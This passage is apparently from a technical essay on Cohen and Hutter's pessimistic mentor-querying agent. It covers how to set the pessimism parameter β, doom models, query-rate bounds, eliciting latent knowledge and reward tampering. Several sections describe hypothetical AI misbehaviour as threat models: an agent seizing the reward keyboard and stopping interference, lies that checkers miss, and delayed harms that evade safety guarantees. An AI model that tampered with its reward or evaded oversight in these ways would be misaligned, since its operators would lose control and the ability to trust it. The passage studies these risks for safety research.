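If the bound is above 1, this proof cannot show that the agent is safe, but the agent may still be safe. In the forum post on Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen expected that much lower values of β would prevent one familiar kind of disaster. An advanced agent in Oxford might have two hypotheses about its reward. The first is that the reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and the second is that it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that believed the second would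 take over the world if it could, to make sure that the right keys get pressed. If the plausible set includes the first hypothesis, that plan has a low pessimistic value, because the operators would be unhappy with it. The satisfaction hypothesis is ordinary and should have far more weight than a doom model, so a much lower β should be enough to include it. The argument is informal, and Cohen and Hutter do not claim that it settles the matter.

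The proof also leads to a higher β than necessary, because it relies on a single doom model, while a rich collection contains a doom version of every model. Suppose the models are programs, and each program's doom version has c_E times its weight. Until E happens, the doom versions have a combined weight of at least c_E, whatever the agent observes. Under the total-weight rule, the excluded programs have a combined weight of less than 1 − β. So if 1 − β is no larger than c_E, at least one doom version is always in the plausible set, and the agent never causes E first. For c_E = 2⁻²⁰, this requires a β of about 0.999999 instead of one with 38 nines.

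This shortcut requires the factor c_E to be the same for every program. Cohen and Hutter do not assume this, and their theorem allows any prior that gives each model some weight. The shortcut also fails for the relative-weight rule, which can exclude any number of low-weight models that predict the same danger. Ebtekar and Cohen add up the weight of doom hypotheses in a similar way for a different agent, which is why their 2026 bound does not contain w(μ).

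### One setting for many events

Cohen and Hutter state their theorem for one event at a time, but their proof shows that a designer who fears a million different events does not need to divide the tolerated risk δ among them, with one millionth for each.

The only random quantity in the proof is the lowest weight that the true model ever reaches. Suppose the designer chooses β for c_E = 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 1%. With probability at least 99%, the true model's weight never falls to 1% of its prior value, so every doom model with a c_E of 2⁻²⁰ or more stays in the plausible set until its own event happens. If the weight does fall that far, many of these models could leave the set at once, but the total chance of this is at most 1%. The same β therefore covers every event simple enough to have a c_E of 2⁻²⁰ or more, including events nobody has thought of and harmless ones such as the first rose of a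 new colour.

### Which events and which lists of models qualify

The proof works only if the doom model is on the agent's list of models. If it is missing, the plausible set may contain no model that predicts a bad outcome from E, in which case β makes no difference.

Cohen and Hutter ensure that the list contains the doom model by including every world-model that some program can run within set limits on time and memory. A program for the doom model has to run the true model and also check at every timestep whether E has just happened. The time spent on these checks adds up, so each one must take less time than the overall limit allows. If a world-model may use total time proportional to t³ for the first t steps, the check at step t may use time proportional to t². All the checks together then take time at most proportional to t³, and the doom model stays within the limit. If the limit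 allows any polynomial in t, each check may also take any polynomial time.

They point out that any other list would work as well if it contains the doom version of each of its models. Someone with a short, hand-written list could add doom versions for particular events. But that person would have to name the events, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary. A neural network that has learned to predict ordinary data may not represent doom models at all.

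### What the guarantee leaves open

The protection covers only the first occurrence of E. If E happens and the reward is still positive, the doom model's certain prediction was wrong, so its weight drops to zero. In a comment on the forum post, Rohin Shah gave the example of a big red button that the agent, with high probability, never pushes unless it has seen the mentor push it. Once the mentor has pushed it and the reward has stayed positive, the doom model no longer makes the agent cautious about pushing it.

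But "E happens for the second time" is also an event with its own doom model. Ebtekar and Cohen calculate that, for their agent, singling out the n-th occurrence takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂(n + 1) extra bits. For the thousandth occurrence, this is roughly 17 bits, or five more nines in β. If the threshold is well above what the first occurrence requires, the agent will remain wary of E through many repetitions.

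Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a system that records harm. The true theory predicts whether harm occurs, and a second theory predicts whether the recorder registers harm. As long as the recorder works, the two theories make identical predictions and the ratio of their weights stays fixed, so a small enough α probably keeps both in the plausible set. If the true theory counts tampering with the recorder as harm, an AI system can try to avoid the first instance of tampering. If the recorder fails, its records agree with the second theory, and the true theory can lose weight very quickly.

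The mentor may still cause E, and Ebtekar and Cohen warn that a mentor inherits the situation that earlier actions created. A person who would never knowingly flood a garden might do so by opening a tap that the agent has connected to the wrong pipe. But if E is "someone takes an action that the mentor would never take", then by definition the mentor cannot cause it, so with high probability it never happens. Cohen and Hutter call this corollary "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". The corollary requires a program that can tell, within the limits, which actions the mentor would never take. That is plausible if the mentor is a short program, but much less so if the mentor is a person.

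Delayed harm is a more serious gap. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with the same probability as in the main theorem, a plan has no pessimistic value from the moment it causes E. The agent therefore never has a reason to cause E as a step towards something else. But rewards that arrive before E still count. Suppose a treatment makes the plants flourish for 500 days and then kills the soil. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the rewards after day 500 make up less than 0.7% of the total, so a doom model for dead soil hardly lowers the value of the treatment. By day 500, every action may lead to dead soil, so the agent defers to a mentor under the zero condition, but the mentor can no longer prevent the harm.

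Taking an action that will probably kill the soil later is a separate event. To recognise it, a program would have to forecast both the garden and the agent's later choices, which can take far more computation than checking the soil.

### If the true world is not on the list

The theorem assumes that the true model has a positive prior weight. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research agenda led to a framework called infra-Bayesianism, raised this with Cohen in an online discussion. Infra-Bayesian agents also plan for the worst case, but each of their hypotheses is a set of probability distributions, which can leave parts of the world undescribed. Kosoy understood Cohen and Hutter to be using pessimism to avoid traps (mistakes that cannot be undone) and assuming that the agent's models include the true one. In her understanding, infra-Bayesianism has little to do with traps and doesn't need that assumption.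 Cohen agreed that the theorems make the assumption, but replied that the procedure for picking actions resembles infra-Bayesianism whether or not the theorems apply. In Cohen's view, the two of them were proving very different things about similar objects. Kosoy accepted that both methods choose the option with the best worst case and that there might be a way to merge them.

Cohen's reply describes the agent fairly, but the guarantee still fails if w(μ) is zero, because the bound then divides by zero. Bengio and colleagues describe what can happen to the weights. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's list contains only two models, one giving heads a 60% chance and the other 40%. Each model's weight comes arbitrarily close to 1 and arbitrarily close to 0, again and again, so neither model has the protection that Doob's inequality gives a true model.

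*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's framework, argues that real agents are always in this position, because the world is more complex than any hypothesis that an agent inside it could compute, and because it contains the agent, which cannot hold a perfect model of itself. One commenter doubted that learning always requires the ability to compute the truth, and gave the example of a learner that must find out whether a function returns the size of a network's largest fully connected group of points or of its largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the function's value on one fully connected network shows which function it is. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that a list of hypotheses that people can write down and a machine can feasibly learn from will almost certainly not contain an exact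 description of the universe.

That answer seems right for any agent someone could build. It applies less strongly to the ideal agent, which has unlimited computing power and a list of every computable world-model. The shortcut that adds up the doom versions of all programs is also less affected, because it does not use the true model. It only needs some program on the list to give the agent's history a positive probability. A safety guarantee of this kind may therefore hold even if the true model is not on the list, although the agent could still perform badly.

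### Numbers that the designer does not have

Of the three quantities on the right of the recipe, the designer gets to choose only δ.

The designer could know w(μ) only by knowing which model is true, and would then have little need for an agent that learns. Even a rough guess is difficult with a prior based on program length, because the length of the shortest program for the real world is unknown and depends on the programming language. If that program is 100 bits longer in one language than in another, the permitted 1 − β differs by a factor of about 10³⁰. Cohen and Hutter consider w(μ) less of a problem than it looks, because experience under the mentor's control can raise the true model's weight before the agent starts to act.

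To calculate c_E, the designer needs to know how complex the feared event is. An upper limit on the event's computational complexity is enough to choose the list of world-models, but choosing β also requires an upper limit on the length of the event's description. Events that a program can check quickly can have descriptions of any length, so c_E can be arbitrarily close to zero, and no single β below 1 covers all of them. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to recognise, from a machine's observations, that everyone is probably about to die.

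A cautious designer could choose low guesses for both w(μ) and c_E. But the recipe provides no basis for deciding how low to go, and each halving of either guess also halves 1 − β.

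## Estimating how often the agent will ask its mentor

Setting β very high for safety makes the agent query its mentor more often, and each query takes up the mentor's time. Anyone who can list the agent's models can calculate how the probability of a query on a single decision depends on β. The total number of queries over the agent's lifetime is much harder to estimate.

### One decision at several values of β

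At a fixed history, raising β either raises the probability that the agent asks its mentor or leaves it unchanged. The agent asks when X exceeds Y + Z or when Y is zero, where X is the value of a randomly drawn mentor-model in a randomly drawn world-model, Y is the highest pessimistic value that any policy achieves, and Z is noise. Only Y depends on β. With a higher β, the agent adds models to the plausible set in the same order but stops no earlier, so the set can gain models but not lose any. The worst case for each policy therefore stays the same or gets worse, and Y stays the same or falls.

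Suppose an agent has two options, a and b, and four world-models. It has seen enough of the mentor to be sure that the mentor would choose b, and Z is spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0 |

At β = 0.9, the plausible set contains models 1 and 2. The worst-case value is 0.7 for action a and 0.5 for action b, so the agent takes action a. The agent never asks the mentor, because the mentor's choice is worth at most 0.6 in any model, which is less than 0.7.

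At β = 0.97, model 3 joins the set. The worst case for *a* drops to 0, so the agent prefers *b*, whose worst case is 0.4. If the agent draws model 1, X is 0.6, which is 0.2 above that worst case. It then asks if Z is below 0.2, which has a probability of 0.1. If it draws model 2, the gap is 0.1 and the probability is 0.05. Models 3 and 4 never lead to a query. The overall probability of asking is 0.80 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 8.75%. An agent that made 480 such decisions in a working day would ask about 42 times.

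At β = 0.995, all four models are in the set. The value of *a* is zero under model 3 and the value of *b* is zero under model 4, so the zero condition holds and the agent always asks.

| β | Models in the set | Agent's preference | Query probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.80 | 1 | a | 0 |
| from 0.80 to just under 0.95 | 1, 2 | a | 0 |
| from 0.95 to just under 0.99 | 1, 2, 3 | b | 8.75% |
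| 0.99 and above | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 100% |

The query probability changes in jumps, so raising β from 0.989 to 0.99 takes the agent from asking in one of every eleven decisions to asking every time. The last jump is large because of the zero condition. If model 4 gave b a value of 0.001 instead of 0, the agent would ask only 28.5% of the time at β = 0.995. With this noise, the query probability cannot exceed 50% unless the zero condition holds, because X is never more than 1 above Y.

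The last jump also depends on the definition, in which Cohen and Hutter let the agent choose only among deterministic policies. A policy that tossed a coin between actions a and b would have a worst-case value of 0.15, so an agent that could choose it would not meet the zero condition. That agent would take action a with probability 1/2, even though a plausible model predicts that a ends all reward.

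At β = 0.9, the agent takes action a without asking, even though it gives a 4% probability to a world in which a is ruinous. It asks when the mentor might earn more than the agent would in its own worst case, rather than when its own plan might do harm. It keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the world, so it doesn't take the mentor's avoidance of a as evidence that a is dangerous. At β = 0.97, the agent's queries change nothing, because the mentor chooses action b and the agent would have too.

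β is not the only setting that affects the number of queries. Cohen and Hutter require only that Z is positive, that it can be arbitrarily close to zero, and that it sometimes exceeds 1. A designer could set Z to 2 in 99% of cases and draw it evenly between 0 and 2 in the rest. At β = 0.97 the query probability would then be 0.0875% instead of 8.75%, and the theorems would still hold. The agent would learn from its mentor much more slowly, though, and queries under the zero condition would be as frequent as before.

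### From one decision to a lifetime

This argument does not prove that a more pessimistic agent asks more often over its whole lifetime, because two agents with different values of β soon act differently and from then on have different histories.

In the example, the agent with β = 0.97 takes b and collects evidence about it. Suppose the observed rewards are twice as probable under models 1 and 2 as under models 3 and 4. Models 1 and 2 then have 97.4% of the weight, so model 3 leaves the set. If the values have not changed, the agent switches to a and stops asking its mentor, although it has learned nothing new about a. Model 3 was the only plausible model that assigned a low value to a, and it left the set because it was wrong about b. Evidence of this kind would not remove a doom model, which makes the same predictions as the true model until its event happens.

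The agent with the higher β can also ask fewer questions in total. Suppose action a moves the agent permanently to a greenhouse full of equipment it has never used, while action b keeps it in its old garden. The agent with β = 0.9 takes a without asking, and may then need help with every machine. The agent with β = 0.97 stays in the garden and asks less and less as its models come to agree about b.

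### What happens in the limit

In their limited-querying theorem, Cohen and Hutter prove that, for every pessimism parameter β strictly between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent queries its mentor tends to zero with probability 1.

1. The zero condition holds only finitely many times, because the rewards that the agent actually receives stay above a positive floor.
2. Choose a small number ε. Some finite group of pairs, each made up of a world-model and a mentor-model, eventually has more than 1 − ε of the total weight, and every pair in the group keeps a positive weight in the limit. From some point on, the agent draws a pair from outside the group with a probability of at most ε.
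3. For each pair in the group, the agent's own policy is, in the limit, worth at least as much in the true world as the mentor-model is worth in the pair's world-model. Y approaches the true value of the agent's policy, so any amount by which X exceeds Y shrinks to zero.
4. Z is always positive, so the probability that Z is smaller than this shrinking gap also goes to zero. The query probability therefore ends up below 2ε, and ε can be as small as one likes.

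The third step takes the most argument. Suppose some pair kept its weight and kept predicting clearly more reward than the agent earns. The agent would then repeatedly have at least some fixed probability of querying the mentor, so from time to time the mentor would act for many steps in a row. The agent would learn from these runs what the mentor's behaviour leads to over that many steps. If the mentor's advantage came within that time, the agent would copy the behaviour, so the advantage must come later. Repeating this reasoning for longer and longer runs moves the advantage further into the future, until discounting makes it too small to matter.

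This argument shows why the theorem gives no useful rate. Suppose the pair predicts a value 0.35 higher than the agent earns, the world-model has weight 0.8, the mentor-model has weight 0.9, and the discount factor is 0.99. The proof then guarantees a query probability of at least 1.8% at each relevant step, but it relies on runs of up to 189 queries in a row. The guaranteed probability of such a run is about 10⁻³³⁰, which is enough for the proof because it only requires a probability above zero. An actual agent would probably learn from much shorter demonstrations.

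The theorem also does not bound the total number of queries. It is consistent with the query probability falling in any of the following ways.

| Query probability at step t | Expected queries in the first 1,000 steps | Expected queries in the first million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1/t | 7.5 | 14 |
| 1/√t | 62 | 2,000 |
| 1/log₂(t + 1) | 123 | 54,500 |

Only the first row has a finite total over all time. In a comment on the forum post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Rohin Shah wrote that the agent queries its mentor finitely many times. That would require the query probabilities to have a finite sum, which is more than the theorem proves.

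β does not appear in the theorem either. An agent with β = 0.999999 must wait until all but a millionth of the weight is on models that predict its own behavior well, and the theorem does not show how long that takes.

A low query rate is not evidence that things have gone well. Cohen and Hutter compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position. If the agent has already ruined the garden, they compare the agent with a mentor who takes over the ruined garden. Once the agent knows that the mentor could do no better there, it has no reason to ask.

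### Why finite bounds are hard to prove

Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but they write that, to their knowledge, nobody had found a finite performance bound for agents in general environments, except for bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own behaviour. The obstacle is traps. Suppose one of two doors leads to full reward forever and the other to none, and nothing the agent has seen shows which is which. An agent that has to choose by itself gets no reward in one of the two possible worlds, and nothing it learns later can repair the loss. So there can be no general bound on regret, the amount by which an agent's reward falls short of what a better policy would have earned.

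A mentor can help the agent avoid a catastrophe only if the agent asks in the situations where it needs guidance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that there can be too many of these situations for the agent to ask about. In the proof, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the interval is split into equal sections such that a query in one section reveals nothing about any other. With a million inputs, 1,000 queries and 30,000 sections, at least 29,000 sections contain no query, and the agent must handle about 33 inputs in each of them without guidance. If the share of timesteps with a query shrinks toward zero as the number of timesteps grows, the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if it knows all the inputs in advance and a perfectly safe policy exists.

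This does not contradict Cohen and Hutter's results, which concern one fixed world and one fixed mentor as time goes to infinity. In the worst case, the mentor's policy instead becomes more complicated as the time horizon grows. But an agent that must be safe in every such world up to a given horizon has to keep asking its mentor a substantial share of the time in some of them.

Stronger assumptions make finite results possible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) shows that an agent's average regret can go to zero while it asks at a vanishing share of timesteps, even in worlds with traps. The paper compares the agent's run with a separate run in which the mentor acts from the beginning, which is a stricter comparison than Cohen and Hutter's. If the mentor's first step leads to heaven and the agent's leads to hell, the agent's regret after T steps is T −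 1. The most general version of the result assumes that advice carries over between similar states, so that taking the mentor's action for one state while in another loses at most a constant times the distance between the two. The states must also contain everything relevant to the future. Cohen and Hutter's agent works without either assumption.

Two related designs do have explicit limits on queries in general environments. The limit for Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitation learner depends on α, and the limit for Ebtekar and Cohen's agent depends on L, the size of the very low reward that it imagines.

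### How harmless novelty forces queries

For very high values of β, we can use the doom models in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof to estimate a lower bound on part of the query count, although Cohen and Hutter do not draw this conclusion.

Let E be the event "it is now timestep N". Every action at timestep N causes E, so if the doom model for E is in the plausible set then, the agent has to ask its mentor. An ordinary reward then rules out that doom model but not the one for timestep N + 1, and the agent learns nothing about gardening from the query.

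If β is high enough to guard against every event up to a certain complexity, the agent must therefore ask its mentor at every timestep whose number can be described within that limit. With a prior based on program length, describing the number N takes at most about log₂ N + 2 log₂ log₂(N + 1) bits, a formula Ebtekar and Cohen also use for repeated events. All small numbers have short descriptions, so at first the agent must ask at every timestep.

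| Extra bits that β guards against | Length of the unbroken stretch of queries | Duration at one decision per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,500 steps | 1.8 hours |
| 30 | 2.4 million steps | 28 days |
| 40 | 1.2 billion steps | 38 years |
| 100 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ steps | 5 × 10¹⁸ years |

These figures leave out the fixed code that connects the check for N to the rest of the program. Ten bits of such code would make the stretches a hundred to a thousand times shorter. After each stretch, the forced queries are scattered, because some large numbers, such as a million or 2¹⁰⁰⁰, have much shorter descriptions than their neighbours.

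The arrival of a timestep is only the simplest example. Ebtekar and Cohen measure how novel a moment is by the length of the shortest program that reads the history and stops exactly there. Such a program can always count timesteps, so a moment is never harder to single out than its number is to specify. A shorter program may also exist, such as one that stops at the first frost. On that day, both watering in frost and leaving the plants dry in frost are new. One doom model can rule out watering and another can rule out every other action, just as models 3 and 4 ruled out a and b.

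Each extra bit of complexity the designer guards against allows up to twice as many descriptions, and so can double the number of events that make the agent ask its mentor. In the table, each bit lengthens the stretch by a factor of about 1.8 at first, and the factor approaches 2 for longer descriptions. Events the agent can avoid, such as the first use of a weedkiller, do not force a query. The agent does something else, and so loses an option instead of using the mentor's time.

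The recipe for β from the safety theorem makes the problem much worse. In the earlier example, it set 1 − β to 7.5 × 10⁻³⁹ to keep a doom model with 20 extra bits plausible even if the true model has almost no weight. But the true model normally gains weight as the agent learns. Once the true model has half of the total weight, every doom model with up to about 125 extra bits has enough weight to be in the set. All timesteps up to about 5 × 10³³ have descriptions that short. At one decision per second, the agent would keep asking at every step for about 10²⁶ years, although the designer only wanted protection against events of 20 bits.

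Most of this comes from the factor w(μ) in the recipe. If the shortcut of adding up the doom versions of all programs applies, a β of about 0.999999 is enough for the same 20 bits, and the argument then guarantees only the first 6,500 queries. All these figures are lower limits, because the agent also asks whenever the mentor seems likely to do better than its cautious plan.

### Whether a safe agent would ever stop asking

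In the same comment on the forum post, Shah doubted that the agent could be both safe and useful. Shah compared pessimism with impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. Both are meant to prevent disasters without using any knowledge of what people value, and Shah thought it unclear whether such a method could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. If β is high enough for people to be confident that the agent is safe, Shah wrote, the agent may always defer to the mentor, which would make it useless. Shah nevertheless considered the work valuable.

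Shah attributed the point about β to Cohen, but Cohen's post raises a slightly different concern, that a sufficiently safe agent might never become much better than a human. Such an agent could still be useful because it would do a person's work without taking up the person's time. An agent that defers forever saves no time, and if its mentor is a trusted program, the designer could get the same behaviour by running that program alone.

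Literal permanent deferral is impossible for the ideal agent because, by the limited-querying theorem, its query probability tends to zero for every β below 1, however close to 1. The timestep example is consistent with this, since for any fixed β only finitely many timestep numbers have doom models with enough weight to force a query on their own. The theorem assumes a lower bound on the rewards and a true model on the agent's list.

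Shah's worry is still justified in practice, because the theorem allows the agent to keep deferring for 10³³ steps, which is permanent for any designer's purposes. Nor could a designer learn in time, by waiting, whether a particular β was too high. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that, with a prior over all computable worlds, confidence in a statement about the whole future, such as "no reward will ever be negative", can grow more slowly than any computable function. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, and a model that predicts disaster at a time step that large keeps its share of the weight until that step arrives.

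## Making do with less pessimism

Most of the nines in a safe β come from the true model's low prior weight. In the example where β needs 38 nines after the decimal point, that weight accounts for about 30 of them, the complexity of the event for six, and the tolerated risk for two. A designer who wants a more useful agent can try to raise the true model's weight, shorten the list of models, or apply pessimism to fewer questions. The alternative is to accept a moderate β and rely on weaker arguments for safety.

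### Letting the mentor go first

Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent's life could begin with a long run of actions chosen by the mentor. The agent updates its weights during the run, and the posterior at the end serves as its new prior. If the true model's weight has risen from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to one half, then for δ = 1% and c_E = 2⁻²⁰ the recipe for β gives

$$1-\beta \;\le\; 0.01 \times 2^{-20} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \;\approx\; 4.8\times 10^{-9}$$

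instead of 7.5 × 10⁻³⁹, so eight nines are enough. Ebtekar and Cohen call the 2020 safety bound looser than their own because it depends on the complexity of the environment, and a warm-up removes most of that dependence.

The warm-up need not be very long. To reach a posterior probability of one half, the true model has to give the history about 2¹⁰⁰ times the probability that its rivals give it on average. If the rivals typically give each observation half the probability that the true model does, 100 observations are enough. If they typically give each observation only 0.07% less probability, it takes about 100,000.

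A warm-up also shortens the time the agent spends asking for help. At the β with 38 nines, doom models for the arrival of a new timestep could keep it asking for 10²⁶ years. At the new β, they force it to ask at every timestep only until about timestep 310,000, which is three and a half days at one decision per second. If the warm-up lasts longer than that, this period of constant asking ends before the agent starts to act.

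The number c_E does not change, however long the warm-up lasts, because the true model and its doom model make the same predictions until E happens. Even indirect evidence, such as a label saying the weedkiller is harmless to soil, cannot separate them, because both models predicted that label equally well. For an event that takes 1,000 extra bits to describe, β must therefore still be extremely close to 1, since the largest permitted 1 − β rises only from 7.4 × 10⁻³³⁴ to 4.7 × 10⁻³⁰⁴. If the mentor causes E during the warm-up without ill effect, the agent starts out with no protection against causing E itself.

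The true model may also never reach half of the posterior weight. Any model that agrees with it about everything the mentor does, and differs only about untried actions, keeps its weight relative to the true model. If such models start with a thousand times the true model's weight, the true model cannot rise above about 0.1%, and 1 − β has to be about 9.5 × 10⁻¹² or less. That is still far less pessimistic than a β with 38 nines. However, the designer can see from the posterior only that some model has half of the weight, not whether it is the true one. If the true model is a different one with less than 0.5% of the weight, the β with eight nines gives no guarantee.

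### Limiting what the models may compute

The designer can also shorten the list of world-models by tightening the limits on computing time and memory. This removes the doom models of events that take too much time or memory to recognise. At any given β, the agent then has fewer reasons to refuse an action or to ask its mentor.

The time limit has little effect on β itself. Removing models that hold nine tenths of the prior weight makes every remaining weight ten times larger, so β needs one fewer nine. For β to need 30 fewer nines, the limit would have to remove all but 10⁻³⁰ of the prior weight. No time limit can do that with a prior based on program length, because short, fast programs for trivial worlds hold far more than 10⁻³⁰ of the weight. The ratio c_E stays the same as long as both the true model and the doom model remain on the list.

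The theorem then no longer covers events that take too much computation to detect, whatever the value of β. The tightest time limit that Cohen and Hutter's assumptions allow is total time proportional to the number of steps, which leaves a fixed amount of time for each check. That is enough to check whether the soil moisture has just fallen to zero. To check from the record whether it has just reached its lowest level ever, a program would have to go through the whole history, which takes longer at every step. The theorem's condition is stricter than necessary here, since a doom model could keep the lowest reading so far in memory and compare each new reading with it. But no such shortcut is likely for "someone has just done something that will probably kill the soil next year", which requires a forecast. A tight limit is therefore most likely to exclude slow, delayed disasters.

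The designer also cannot tighten the limit at will, because the true model has to fit within it as well. If it doesn't, its weight is zero and the theorem fails. A limit loose enough for a realistic world does not make the agent practical either. Ebtekar and Cohen describe the algorithm that defends against quickly decidable events as still very slow.

### Being pessimistic about fewer questions

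In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposes that an agent be pessimistic about certain questions and risk-neutral otherwise. Cohen's example is an agent that has a set of labelled truths and lies and is pessimistic only about whether it is lying. It could average over its world-models as usual to predict rewards, but treat a statement as a lie if it counts as one under any plausible definition of lying.

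This needs a much lower β, because the protection no longer comes from a doom model. The correct definition of lying only has to stay in the plausible set, so 1 − β can be as large as δ times that definition's weight, without the factor c_E. The labelled examples can also raise this weight directly. Suppose they leave only two definitions, one on which a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and one on which it is a statement that a human checker would recognise as false. If the first has a quarter of the weight, accepting a 1% risk that it drops out of the plausible set allows 1 − β = 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, or β = 0.9975. As long as the first definition stays in the set, the agent avoids even lies that no human would notice.

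Cohen applies the same idea to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a puzzle that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021. An AI system guards a diamond, and people train a second program, the reporter, to report whether the diamond is still there. One possible reporter translates the system's latent knowledge. Another predicts what a person watching the video would say, so it gives the wrong answer if a thief makes the video show the diamond after stealing it. Both match the training labels as long as the labels are correct. Cohen suggests keeping several reporters that fit the data and raising the alarm if any of them reports that the diamond is gone. Alternatively, the designers could train a single reporter with a small penalty for reporting that the diamond is there, so that it gives that answer only where fitting the data all but requires it.

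Both examples depend on correct labels. Cohen considers it easy to supply data in which lying has always received the lowest return, but a single lie that the checkers missed would make that description false. Suppose the correct definition allows a 1% chance of a wrong label. The label on each missed lie then has probability 0.01 under the correct definition and 0.99 under the definition based on what a checker would notice. Five missed lies reduce the correct definition's relative weight by a factor of nearly 10¹⁰, and at β = 0.9975 the correct definition is no longer in the set.

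A more recent use of narrow pessimism is in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers and a program picks the one with the highest estimated reward. That may simply be the answer whose reward the program overestimates most. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts random network distillation, a technique that detects unfamiliar inputs by measuring how badly one network predicts the output of another, randomly initialised network. The paper proves that this can produce pessimistic reward estimates in simple linear and two-layer networks, and that it improves on ordinary best-of-N sampling in a simplified setting meant to build intuition, not to model language realistically. The pessimism applies only to an answer's estimated reward, not to all the possible consequences of giving it.

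Selective pessimism no longer protects against harms that nobody named. A gardening agent that is pessimistic only about lying would average over its models as usual, get 0.76 for the weedkiller and 0.67 for its routine, and spray, then describe the result honestly. Cohen and Hutter designed their agent because people cannot list every bad outcome in advance, and having a designer choose the questions brings that problem back. A broad question such as "would the operators object to this?" covers more, but its correct answer is harder to define and label, so that answer would probably start with less weight.

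### Adding data and complexity

The same post describes two further ways to reduce the drawbacks of pessimism. One is to add training data showing that ordinary actions are fine. Cohen's example of a pointless fear is that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. If a model predicts certain ruin from such a trip, one uneventful crossing refutes it. If it predicts a 10% chance of ruin each time, 132 uneventful crossings reduce its weight by a factor of a million relative to a model that predicts safe trips. At 1%, it takes 1,375. With such data, an agent with a high β refuses fewer harmless actions, but only among those that someone has already tried, and the β that safety requires stays the same. If a model predicts ruin only on the 2,000th crossing, 1,999 safe crossings don't reduce its relative weight at all.

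The other way is to find training methods that make the bad hypotheses more complex. In the diamond example, suppose the honest reporter, which translates the system's knowledge, takes 40 more bits to describe than the misleading one, which predicts what a person would say. The honest reporter then has about 10⁻¹² of their combined weight, so the cutoff has to be at least that low to keep it. If a new training method adds 30 bits to the misleading reporter's description, the honest reporter's share rises to about 0.001. A cutoff of that size keeps the honest reporter and excludes a fear of ferries whose weight is one millionth of the leading model's.

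A bad hypothesis here is one that would lead the agent to do harm if the agent believed it. Doom models predict harm, so they provide the protection in Cohen and Hutter's theorem. A method that made doom models more complex would reduce c_E and require a higher β. Designers would therefore have to make bad hypotheses more complex without doing the same to doom models, and they can do that only for bad hypotheses they have already identified.

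### Settling for a moderate β

Cohen adds that an agent hampered by too much pessimism would fail gracefully rather than catastrophically. This is a good reason to start with a high β, but it is less helpful for deciding when to stop lowering it, because each reduction may make the agent more useful and problems may not appear until β is already too low.

By Cohen and Hutter's rule of thumb, a 99% pessimistic agent should exploit any pattern that it is more than 99% sure of from its observations, and it may exploit some less certain ones too. A 0% pessimistic agent plans with its single most probable model, which they consider close to optimal, while people seem to fall well short of optimal. They therefore argue that more pessimistic agents should still do modestly better than a human mentor, unless performance drops suddenly as β rises.

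The argument about performance has to be informal because the only stronger result for agents in general environments is asymptotic optimality, which means learning to do as well as any policy could. An agent with that property eventually has to try every sequence of actions, including irreversible ones, so it cannot be safe.

The rule of thumb can fail because the plausible set depends on how the weight is divided among models. Suppose a pattern is real in 96 models, each with a weight of 0.01, and a coincidence in one model with a weight of 0.04. The agent is 96% confident in the pattern. But the coincidence model has the largest weight, so at β = 0.95 it is the first to enter the plausible set, and the agent has to plan for the pattern being false. Performance can also drop suddenly, because adding one more model to the set can trigger the zero condition. The informal case for competence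 at β = 0.99 is still plausible, since people miss many well-supported patterns, but it does not hold for every way of dividing the same beliefs among models.

### Whether a moderate β prevents reward tampering

The main safety argument for a moderate β concerns reward tampering (wireheading), in which an agent takes control of the process that delivers its reward. The argument uses the two hypotheses of the agent in Oxford. In the satisfaction model, reward depends on how pleased the operators are, and in the keyboard model, it depends on which keys someone presses. The two models predict the same rewards as long as the operators enter rewards that match how pleased they are.

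An ordinary Bayesian agent would have a reason to experiment by pressing a key itself, seeing whether the reward followed, and changing its strategy based on the result. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that no observation can refute the idea that the designers wanted the reward signal itself. If the agent then wants to keep the signal high forever, it has a reason to stop anyone from interfering, which could mean taking control of much more than a keyboard.

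A pessimistic agent would behave differently if both models were in its plausible set. Suppose both assign ordinary work a value of 0.80. The keyboard model assigns a value of 1 to permanently seizing the keyboard, and the satisfaction model assigns it 0.10 because the operators would be appalled. The worst case for seizing it is then 0.10, so the agent keeps working even without a doom model in its set.

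Cohen and Hutter call both halves of this argument informal and say that a pessimist should take the worrying half more seriously than the reassuring one.

The argument fails if the satisfaction model is not in the set. Suppose the evidence has eliminated every model except the satisfaction model and the keyboard model, and the satisfaction model takes extra bits to describe. Each extra bit halves the satisfaction model's weight relative to the keyboard model's.

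| Extra bits for the satisfaction model | Its share of the weight | In the set at β = 0.95 | In the set at β = 0.99 | In the set at β = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.9% | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | 1.5% | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | 0.1% | no | no | yes |
| 20 | 0.0001% | no | no | no |

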